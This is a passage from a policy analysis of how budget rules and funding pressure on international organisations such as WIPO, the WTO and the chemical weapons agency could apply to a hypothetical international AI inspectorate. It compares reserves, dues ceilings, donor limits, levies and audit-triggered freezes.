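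A freeze on the US contribution would have cost WIPO very little. *WIPO's Gurry Discusses Iran/North Korea; Denies Whistleblower Retaliation* (New, 2012) reports that some 93% of WIPO's budget came from fees and that the US government contributed only about $1.1 million a year. WIPO was spending over 300 million Swiss francs a year, so the US contribution would have covered little more than a day's spending.

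In 2015 the State Department withheld part of the US contribution to WIPO under a whistleblower protection law. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* puts the penalty at 15% and notes that the United States has used it only against WIPO. On a contribution of $1.1 million, the penalty is $165,000, which WIPO spends in between four and five hours. Ros-Lehtinen called it "not nearly enough" to deter Gurry.

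American inventors and companies paid WIPO far more in fees than their government paid in contributions. But the government could not stop those fees without leaving the patent treaty, which would have hurt the applicants, and it does not control how WIPO spends them. In 2025 the United States dissociated itself from WIPO's budget for 2026 and 2027. It objected, among other things, that the budget moved fees from the patent and trademark systems to a registry of regional product names that the United States has not joined, according to the US patent office (USPTO, 2025).

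In July 2012, before the United States had withheld any money, WIPO announced that it would no longer send computers to any country and would review its aid, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Announces New Policy on Assistance to North Korea, Iran* (2012). In September, a UN sanctions committee found that the shipments to North Korea had not broken UN sanctions, though it thought WIPO should have asked first, as Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Sanctions Committee Finds No Violation In WIPO Shipments To North Korea* (2012) reports. Publicity and the threat of an investigation are the most likely reasons WIPO changed its policy, and it is debatable whether the shipments were an abuse.

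American pressure achieved less for the whistleblowers. WIPO's members re-elected Gurry in 2014. The UN oversight office that Congress had helped to create then investigated him, but the chair of WIPO's General Assembly refused to let member states see its report, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Citing Toxic Environment, US Congress Members Urge Secretary Kerry* (2016). Gurry stayed until his second term ended in 2020. The American penalty was weak because of the fees, but other governments also chose to keep him when they could have replaced him without changing the budget.

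### The same pressure on independent work

Governments have also used budgets against agencies that were doing what most members had asked. In June 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then its own inspectors could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. Russia, Syria's ally, argued that only the UN Security Council could assign blame and that the organisation was therefore exceeding its powers. The Soviet Union had made much the same argument when it refused to pay for peacekeeping in the 1960s.

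The next budget included money for the investigators who would do this work. The organisation's members normally adopt its budget by consensus, but its treaty allows a two-thirds vote if they can't agree. In November 2018 they approved the budget by 99 votes to 27, despite opposition from Russia and Iran. With 126 countries voting, the opponents would have needed 43 votes to block it. In April 2020 the new team published its first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017.

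The United States did better at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2019. It accused the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, of exceeding its authority and missing deadlines. It also complained that the body's part-time judges could earn more than 300,000 Swiss francs a year. In November it held up the WTO's entire budget for 2020. The other members gave way in December and accepted a budget that limited the judges' combined fees to 100,000 francs for the year, a cut of nearly 90%, and cut the body's operating fund by about 95%.

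WTO rules allow members to adopt the budget by a two-thirds majority, as long as that includes more than half of all members. The other members could probably have outvoted the United States, which paid only about 12% of the dues, but they decided by consensus, as they usually did. The concession also seemed small because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so the Appellate Body would soon have too few to hear new appeals, whatever its budget.

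The cut took most of the judges' funding and left the rest of the WTO's budget intact. Separate budget lines let funders stop one abusive programme without damaging others, but they also make it easier to punish one independent office.

| Case | Who applied pressure | Money at stake | What other members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 1998–99 | European Parliament | None, as the Commission had already spent it | Governments recommended approving the accounts |
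| UN inspector general, 1993–94 | United States | About 5% of the regular budget | Agreed to the reform |
| WIPO, 2012–15 | United States | At most 0.3% of the budget | Re-elected the director-general |
| Chemical weapons agency, 2018 | Russia and Iran | The whole budget for 2019 | Outvoted them |
| WTO, 2019 | United States | The whole budget for 2020 | Gave way to preserve consensus |

Support from other members mattered far more to these results than the amount of money at stake. The United States won its reform at the UN with only 5% of the budget at stake because other members wanted it too. Russia failed at the chemical weapons agency, with the whole budget in dispute, because most members did not support it. The WTO is the exception. Its practice is to decide by consensus, so one member could impose a cut that a vote might have prevented. Members of the chemical weapons agency could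 overrule Russia on the budget by voting, but in 2026 they could not make the United States pay its share.

### What would differ for an AI agency

Budgets usually change once a year, so members who discovered an abuse in January might wait almost twelve months to cut the agency's next budget. An inspector with the right access could copy an AI model in hours, and no later cut would recover the copy. Grant and Keohane point out that accountability works after the fact, though fear of punishment can deter people beforehand. They contrast it with checks such as a veto, which can stop an action before it happens. Control of the budget therefore works better against slow abuses, such as years of careless contracts, than against fast ones.

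Reserves would delay the effect further. If an AI agency held enough money to cover ten months of spending in case the United States and China withheld their dues, it could also keep operating for ten months after every member stopped paying because of an abuse.

Voluntary donors can act faster. In July 2019 journalists published a leaked ethics report that accused senior managers of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, of nepotism and retaliation against employees. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium suspended payments within days. The agency's head, Pierre Krähenbühl, resigned that November, after UN investigators found management problems but no fraud on his part. This is the closest any of these cases comes to showing that suspending payments helped remove an accused leader, although the investigation may have mattered more.

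Donors can also be less careful when they act quickly. In January 2024 Israel accused 12 UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 2023. More than a dozen governments soon suspended about $450 million, even though UNRWA had announced it was dismissing the accused. Most of that money was for people in Gaza and elsewhere who had nothing to do with the attack.

Members might also find it harder to learn of an abuse at an AI agency. The agency would have to keep companies' models and security weaknesses secret from most of its members, and its leaders could use the same secrecy to hide misconduct. Employees revealed problems at the Commission and WIPO, but if AI systems did much of an agency's work, fewer people could notice and report an abuse. Such an agency would also spend less on salaries, the IAEA's largest expense, so it could survive a deeper budget cut.

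An agency that owned many chips could go further and fund itself by renting them out. If it rented them out for 70% of the year and made $1 an hour on each after costs, it would earn about $6,100 a year per chip, so around 82,000 chips would cover a budget of $500 million. At $31,000 each, they would cost about $2.5 billion. Once members had paid for the chips, they could no longer threaten the agency's income, at least until it needed new chips. An agency with advanced models could sell access to them instead, as in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal for a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all human work.

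An inspectorate would need far fewer chips to test models. The risk arises mainly if governments ask one agency to both inspect and build AI, or let inspectors keep and use the models they confiscate.

Even a rich agency would need chips, electricity and premises, all of which governments can withhold. WIPO's lawyer argued that American law did not bind WIPO when it sent Hewlett-Packard computers to North Korea, but the law did bind Hewlett-Packard, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Hold WIPO Accountable and Dissuade Future Violations of U.N. Sanctions*. An AI agency would likewise have to buy most of its chips from companies that must obey American export rules. Cutting off its electricity would work within minutes, but refusing to sell it new chips would take years to have much effect because the old ones would keep working.

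The host government might have promised not to cut off the agency's electricity. In a 1947 agreement, the United States promised to help ensure that the UN's headquarters received electricity and water. An AI agency's agreement with its host would have to specify when the government could shut down the agency's computers, and who would decide whether an abuse had occurred. If the host could decide alone, it could also shut them down because the agency had published an unwelcome report.

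Forethought would divide this power among nine founding governments. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The switches are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they could also stop the agency itself. Because they would do little about a copy of a model running somewhere else, Forethought would also encrypt the models and give each founder a part, if this proves technically feasible. Six of the nine governments would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model.

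## Which budget rules would keep the check and limit capture?

Suppose governments set up an AI inspectorate that spends $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for enforcement, or about $41.7 million a month. All UN members belong to it, including the United States and China, and its inspectors test models at the developers' own sites. Good budget rules would let the members together stop the agency if it abused its powers, but would not let one government stop it for doing its job.

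### What a boycott would cost

If a payer that owes a share *s* of the budget pays nothing for a year, the agency needs reserves worth 12 × *s* months of spending to carry on as planned. On the UN scale the United States would owe 22%, or $110 million, so the agency would need 2.6 months of spending in reserve to cover its refusal to pay. If China refused as well, the agency would lose $210 million and need five months of spending in reserve.

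Dues in proportion to compute would make the gap larger. If members measured compute by data-centre electricity, the United States would owe 45% and China 25%, and the agency would lose $350 million if neither paid. If they counted only AI supercomputers, an American boycott alone would leave nine months of spending unfunded.

A levy on companies would be no safer at first. If each government collected a charge on the AI chips in its territory, and countries hosted these chips in proportion to their data-centre electricity use, a government that kept the proceeds would leave the same funding gap as one that refused to pay compute-based dues.

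With voluntary funding, the loss depends on who gives. According to GAO, the United States provided $17.6 million (64%) of the $27.4 million in voluntary cash for IAEA safeguards in 2022. In the table, the AI agency's largest donor is assumed to give the same share and the second largest 10%.

| Source of the $500 million | Loss if the largest payer stops | Reserves needed | Loss if the two largest stop | Reserves needed |
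|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues on the UN scale | $110 million | 2.6 months | $210 million | 5.0 months |
| Dues scaled to compute | $225 million | 5.4 months | $350 million | 8.4 months |
| Company levy collected by states | $225 million | 5.4 months | $350 million | 8.4 months |
| Voluntary contributions | $321 million | 7.7 months | $371 million | 8.9 months |

These figures are for one year, but under the UN's two-year limit on arrears, the United States and China could withhold payment for almost two years. On the UN scale, the agency would need ten months of reserves to cover that. It would need only two months of reserves to cover late payment, if every other member paid in January and these two paid at the end of September.

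Some money will be missing even without a boycott. The United Nations reported that in 2026 it expected to collect only 91.1% of the year's dues. At that rate the AI agency would be $44.5 million short, or just over a month of spending.

Unpaid dues also remain a debt, which a later government may pay. A donor that stops giving owes nothing, so reserves would only give the agency time to shrink.

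### Three tests for the rules

The rest of the example assumes that dues on the UN scale cover the whole $500 million, unless a rule changes that. The agency then faces three events.

- **A boycott.** Inspectors ask to enter an American developer's data centre, and the United States refuses to pay its $110 million.
- **An earmarked gift.** The United States offers $20 million for extra inspections in China.
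- **Overreach.** The treaty lets inspectors test models only on site, but the director-general tells them to take copies, which a laboratory costing $40 million a year stores and studies.

### Keeping donors out of inspections

The simplest protection against the $20 million American gift is to pay for inspections only from dues, as the IAEA does with its inspectors' salaries. The agency would then have to refuse the gift or spend it on something else.

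But a donation for one purpose can free up dues for another. If the United States gave $20 million for training courses that dues already covered, the agency would have $20 million of dues to spare, and a grateful director-general could spend it on visits to China. The members would therefore have to approve the list of sites to visit, or the formula that selects them, instead of leaving the choice to the director-general.

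The same rule makes it harder for the agency to survive a boycott. Friendly governments might want to replace the missing $110 million, but the agency could not spend their gifts on inspections. Members could allow one exception, for gifts without conditions to a reserve that replaces unpaid dues. A large state would object that it was paying higher dues and had no say in where the inspectors went.

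The agency would still receive gifts for other work, such as developing new tests. *Funding Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2021) lists several ways to regulate them. An organisation could require a minimum number of donors for each project, or limit the share of a project that one donor may fund. It could prohibit donors from attaching certain conditions, and require earmarks to fit a budget or plan that the members or the secretariat had already adopted. It could also specify which officials must approve a gift and make them disclose its conditions. Daugirdas offers these as options because she thinks outsiders know too little about existing informal practice to draft exact rules.

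If the agency required at least three donors for each project and let none of them cover more than 40% of the cost, it would stop a donor that acts alone, but not a group of allies with the same rival. For example, if the agency did accept gifts for inspections, the United States could give only $8 million of the $20 million for visits to China, but Britain and Japan could give $6 million each, and the project would go ahead.

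Even a small group of donors can dominate an office. Daugirdas reports that Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80% of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. Some commentators blame this for the office's reluctance to address human rights violations in governments' counterterrorism work. A rule requiring at least two donors would have allowed this, but a cap of 40% of the budget per donor would have prevented it.

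Limiting the conditions donors can attach would do more to stop the gift for inspections in China. Daugirdas suggests a list of prohibited conditions. Curl adopts her proposals but would list the permitted conditions instead. If the rules only prohibited a donor from naming a country, the United States could still pay for inspections of data centres that use Chinese-designed chips. A list of permitted conditions, such as "for training" or "for equipment at any site", would exclude that offer too, but it would also delay some useful gifts until members updated the list.

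Written rules cannot stop a donor from telling officials privately what it wants. Daugirdas warns that such private understandings are common in international organisations, and that officials who fear losing a gift have a strong incentive to make exceptions. Public disclosure would help outsiders notice when one country's gifts and inspections increased together. Daugirdas doubts that disclosure to members alone would lead to action. She suggests the World Bank as a model for enforcement, because it audits some of its loans at random and lets people harmed by a breach of its rules complain to an independent body.

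Limits on donations to each project can also miss pressure that a donor applies through other projects. In 2016 the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the parties that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut money for humanitarian relief and counterterrorism, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition from the list. He publicly admitted that he had considered what would happen to other children if the UN lost the money. No limit on donations to the office that wrote the list would have prevented this, because the threat was to other programmes. The AI agency would need to limit each donor's share of its total voluntary funding, particularly if it also ran an aid programme.

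Organisations do not always want such rules. WIPO's *acceptance and management of voluntary contributions* allows a trust fund with a single donor and forbids officials to move money between trust funds without the donor's written agreement. This is a formal policy, but it protects the donor's control. Daugirdas fears that organisations might weaken their rules to compete for gifts.

Her limits would also slow a rescue during a boycott. If no donor could give more than 20% of the missing $110 million, or $22 million, the agency would need at least five donors to fill the gap. Ted Turner's gift of about $34 million, which completed the deal on American dues in 2000, would have broken such a rule. A large state would object most to losing control over its own gifts and to publishing their conditions.

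### Pooling the gifts

Donors could instead put untied money into a common pool. The United States could still give $20 million, but it could not use the money to direct the inspectors to China. The pool could also cover part of the funding shortfall during a boycott.

Few donors give untied money. The WHO created a category for untied gifts in about 2004, and Daugirdas reports that it attracted only 4% of the organisation's voluntary money in 2016 and 2017. If 4% of $50 million in gifts to the AI agency were untied, the pool would hold $2 million, which the agency would spend in a day and a half. The UN Environment Programme suggested a voluntary contribution for each member, which brought in more untied money at first but less in later years.

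A large pool would create a different problem if the director-general decided how to spend it. The director-general could use it to run the laboratory that stores copied models even after members refused to fund the laboratory from dues. The members should therefore allocate the pool when they adopt the budget. The WHO adopted part of this rule in 2013, when its members began to approve the whole budget, including the part that donors pay for, and to cap voluntary money for each of six areas of work. A large state would object that an untied gift gave it nothing to show its parliament.

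### Lowering the largest shares

A ceiling on dues reduces the damage one government can do. It matters most when dues are based on compute. A 22% ceiling would lower the American share from 45% and the Chinese share from 25%, and each country would owe $110 million. The other members' combined dues would rise from $150 million to $280 million. The result would be very close to the UN scale, so a low ceiling largely cancels the effect of basing dues on compute.

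A ceiling of 15% on the UN scale would limit the loss from a joint American and Chinese boycott to $150 million, or 3.6 months of spending. The other members would pay $350 million instead of $290 million, an increase of 21%. Japan's bill would rise from about $35 million to $42 million.

The United States would save $35 million a year and China $25 million, so they might welcome the ceiling, although each would lose some influence. Japan, Germany and other members would object more strongly, because they would have to pay more to protect the agency from two richer or larger countries.

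A ceiling does nothing about earmarked gifts. If the agency overreached, a ceiling would spread the power to withhold money more widely, so more governments would have to act together to put serious pressure on it. Members that wanted to stop the copying of models would have to persuade each other, which is harder than acting alone but makes it less likely that one of them is acting only for itself.

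### Building reserves

A reserve equal to five months of spending would cover the shortfall if the United States and China, the two largest payers on the UN scale, both withheld their dues for a year. Members would have to pay $210 million in advance, including $46 million from the United States and $42 million from China. Both governments might ask why they should help pay for a fund meant mainly to withstand their own boycott. If they refused, the other members' $122 million would cover just under three months of spending. Collecting the full $210 million through a 5% surcharge on dues would take more than eight years.

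Existing reserves can be much smaller. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) puts its main reserve at $825,000, which would cover about three weeks of its approved 2025 budget of $13.1 million. Large states may resist bigger reserves on principle. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the UN's Fifth Committee that it had worried about earlier measures, including a larger working capital fund, because they did not deal with the root of the problem.

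The agency's reserves will not last if it has to return money it never received. Suppose it copied the UN's old rule on unspent funds and the United States paid nothing. In the first year it would collect $390 million and leave $110 million of its budget unspent. It would then credit that $110 million to its members, and the members other than the United States would deduct a total of $85.8 million from their dues the next year. Income would fall to $304 million in the second year and $237 million in the third.

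If a member that owed a share *s* of the budget *B* stopped paying, the agency's income in year *n* would be *B* × (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With a share of 22%, the agency would lose another 22% of its income every year, even though every other member paid in full. If the agency returned only money it held in cash, as the UN has now agreed to do, its income would stay at $390 million.

Members could allow the agency to use its reserves only to replace dues that a member had failed to pay, so that the reserves could not prolong an overreach. If members voted to stop funding the laboratory, for example, its staff could not draw on the reserves.

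### Penalising arrears sooner

If members lost their vote when they owed one year's dues instead of two, the most the two largest payers could withhold would fall from about $420 million to $210 million. The agency could then cut its reserves from ten months to five. Chen also suggests fees for late payment, with time for members to adjust. Interest at 5% a year would add about $3.7 million to an American bill paid eight months late.

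The evidence on whether such penalties work is mixed. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on the process and criteria for the implementation of article 184* (2026) compares 13 organisations and finds that all except the WTO can suspend the vote of a member in arrears. Suspension is the only penalty for late dues in the Seabed Authority's treaty, and it rarely matters because members normally decide by consensus. In August 2024, members refused to let seven countries in arrears, including Haiti and Senegal, vote in the election of a new secretary-general. But in June 2026, 49 members were still at least two years behind. Six of them had never paid anything, though together they owed only $91,263.

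A penalty can make many small debtors pay and still leave most of the debt unpaid. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India complained that one UN member owed over 90% of the arrears to the regular budget. That member, the United States, paid enough in 2026 to keep its vote. A rule that took the vote away sooner would probably have brought in more, but only if the United States still thought the vote was worth paying for.

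The AI agency could strengthen the penalty by applying it to committees as well. The International Maritime Organization does this in its council and its main committees. A member in arrears should also lose the right to block a consensus. Otherwise, it could keep its most useful power without paying. The United States would object to the earlier deadline and even more to interest, which Congress ruled out in the first set of Helms-Biden conditions.

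Suspending votes sooner over unpaid dues could protect an agency that had exceeded its mandate. If most members withheld their dues to stop the copying, they would lose their votes and could not adopt a smaller budget. They would have to vote for the smaller budget before withholding dues, which is another reason to give them a lawful way to stop funding one activity.

### Capping a levy

With a company levy, the agency could recover some of its losses by charging more elsewhere. If the United States withheld its 45% share, the remaining countries would have to charge 1.8 times the normal rate (1/0.55) to raise the full $500 million. If China also withheld its share, they would have to charge 3.3 times the normal rate.

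Suppose the treaty caps the rate at twice the normal level. The agency could then replace all the American money, but it would raise only $300 million if both countries left. It would still need reserves for the first year, before governments could change the rate. Companies in the remaining countries would complain that they were paying for the boycott, and some might move their chips to the countries that had left.

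The cap would also stop the secretariat from raising unlimited amounts for its laboratory. But a levy could reduce the members' control if the money arrived automatically. If the rate were set from the approved budget, a vote to cut $40 million would also cut the levy. The cap has no effect on earmarked gifts.

The United States would probably object even to a capped rate, as it did to the shipping charge, because an international body would receive the money.

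### Letting an old budget continue

If members had to agree on each budget by consensus, one objection could leave the agency with nothing to spend in January. The United States could then threaten to object unless the agency stopped inspecting U.S. developers, without withholding any payments.

A three-year budget that continues until members adopt another would remove that threat. If prices rose 3% a year, a budget frozen at $500 million would buy what $458 million had bought three years earlier. The agency would shrink slowly instead of closing, and members would have a reason to agree on a new budget. The rule would not force members to pay, so the agency would still need reserves to cover its costs during the boycott.

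The same rule makes overreach harder to stop. Because the agency gets last year's money when negotiations fail, any government can protect it from a cut by refusing to agree, whereas if failure meant no money, any government could threaten to close it. If China liked what the laboratory had learned from American models, it could block a smaller budget and the laboratory would keep its $40 million.

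Two changes would reduce this danger. Members could adopt budgets by a two-thirds vote when they cannot reach consensus, and they could exclude any activity under an audit freeze from the automatic renewal. A large state would object to losing its yearly chance to bargain. The US Congress would also insist on deciding each year whether to pay the American share, so the United States might accept the three-year budget without guaranteeing its own payment.

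### Giving the largest payers seats

Large payers might accept fewer chances to block the budget if they were guaranteed a role in examining it. The Seabed Authority's Finance Committee is a precedent for such a guarantee. The Authority's assembly elects the committee's 15 members for five-year terms. Under a 1994 agreement (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994), the members must include representatives of the five largest contributors until the Authority has enough other income to pay its administrative costs.

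The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Authority's members must base any decision that affects the budget on the committee's recommendations. Any of the committee's 15 members, including the five largest contributors, can therefore hold up the budget. Committee members may not have a financial interest in activities they advise on, and must keep confidential information secret even after they leave.

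The committee has used its position to examine the secretariat closely. In July 2026 it recommended $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028. This was 17% less than the secretariat had requested, excluding a planned economic commission that the committee wanted members to consider separately.

It also found that officials appeared to have changed staff posts without approval, although the members had repeatedly told them to get it first. It questioned six temporary appointments and expressed "grave concern" at some of the secretariat's answers. It asked for an up-to-date list of posts four weeks before every meeting.

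This is useful evidence that a committee of payers can detect overreach, at least over staff, but weaker evidence that it can stop it, since officials had apparently ignored the earlier instructions. The committee complained that one meeting a year was not enough and that the auditors could not attend. The United States is not a member of the Authority, so nobody knows how the committee would work with an American representative.

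An AI agency could also copy the Authority's rule that the secretary-general may move no more than 15% of the money between parts of the budget. If the AI agency had a $50 million training programme, its director-general could move at most $7.5 million of that to the laboratory without asking the members. The committee was concerned that the Authority's officials may have broken the limit, so auditors would need to check compliance.

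In the invented agency, the five guaranteed seats would go to the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Britain. These seats would help members detect the copying of models, and the committee could review the conditions on gifts. But requiring consensus would make the boycott much worse, because the United States could stop the committee from recommending any budget while also refusing to pay.

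The agency could keep the seats and require 11 of the 15 votes instead of consensus. The five largest payers could then block a budget if they all opposed it, but any four of them would need another member to join them. The United States would probably object, because it fought for consensus at the UN and would lose the power to block the agency's budget by itself.

### Freezing one activity

None of the rules described so far lets members stop the laboratory quickly without affecting the other $460 million of work. A freeze could do this in four steps.

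1. An independent auditor reports that an activity has exceeded the agency's mandate.
2. The agency pauses that activity for 14 days while the members study the report.
3. The members vote. A freeze needs two-thirds of those voting, and its supporters must owe at least half of all dues.
4. If the vote succeeds, the agency sets aside the laboratory's money and continues its other work. The freeze ends after six months unless the members renew it.

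The two-thirds rule prevents a few rich countries from freezing an inspection they dislike, and the requirement for half of all dues prevents many small members from deciding everything for those that pay most. On the UN scale, the United States owes 22% of the dues, so it could not block a freeze through its share alone. The United States and China together could do so only with allies that owed another 8%, which is more than Japan's share.

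Governments already vote on the money for single activities. In 2025 the UN General Assembly approved the budget for its peacekeeping force in Lebanon by 147 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $5.4 Billion UN Peacekeeping Budget For 2025-2026* (2025). It adopted the other peacekeeping budgets without a vote. An earlier Israeli proposal to amend the Lebanon budget received five votes. In this case the majority kept a mission running, but voting on each budget separately would also let a broad majority stop one.

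A freeze would differ from the WTO's 2019 cut to its appeal judges' funding because it would require an audit. In the WTO case, one government's complaint was enough to remove most of the money. With an audit, an inspected state would have to persuade an auditor that inspectors had broken a rule, and objecting to their visit would not be enough. Outside experts served a similar purpose in the European Commission's crisis of 1999. The auditor would need a separate budget, fixed for several years, so that neither the director-general nor an angry member could cut it during an investigation.

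A freeze could not recover a model that inspectors had already copied, so the treaty would also need technical limits on copying. Auditors would have to see how inspectors handled companies' secrets, which would give one more group access to those secrets.

A large state would object that it could not impose the freeze alone. The United States might have good evidence that inspectors were taking American models and still lose the vote, because other governments hoped to benefit. It would then probably stop paying and refuse the inspectors entry, and the agency would be using its reserves again.

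### The rules compared

| Rule | Helps most with | Can make worse | A large state's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dues pay for inspections | Earmarked gift | Boycott, because gifts cannot replace the dues | Higher dues and no say over inspections |
| Ceiling on each member's share | Boycott | None of the three | Japan and Germany would pay more |
| Several donors, a cap on each, permitted conditions | Earmarked gift | Boycott, because one donor cannot fill the gap | Less control over its gifts, and publicity |
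| Pooled untied money | Earmarked gift, and a boycott if the pool is large | Overreach, if the director-general allocates it | Nothing specific to show its parliament |
| Multi-year budget that continues | Boycott, if the same state also blocks the budget | Overreach, because one state can block a cut | Fewer chances to bargain |
| Reserves of five months | Boycott | Overreach, unless reserves only replace unpaid dues | It would help pay for a fund meant to outlast it |
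| Earlier penalties for arrears | Boycott | Overreach, because members that withhold together lose their votes | Earlier payment, and interest |
| Levy with a capped rate | Boycott by one state, after the first year | Overreach, if money arrives without a budget vote | An international body would receive a tax |
| Finance committee seats for the five largest payers | Overreach | Boycott, if the committee needs consensus | Losing its veto, if the committee votes |
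| Freeze after an audit and a broad vote | Overreach | Boycott, if the state that loses the vote stops paying | It could not impose a freeze alone |
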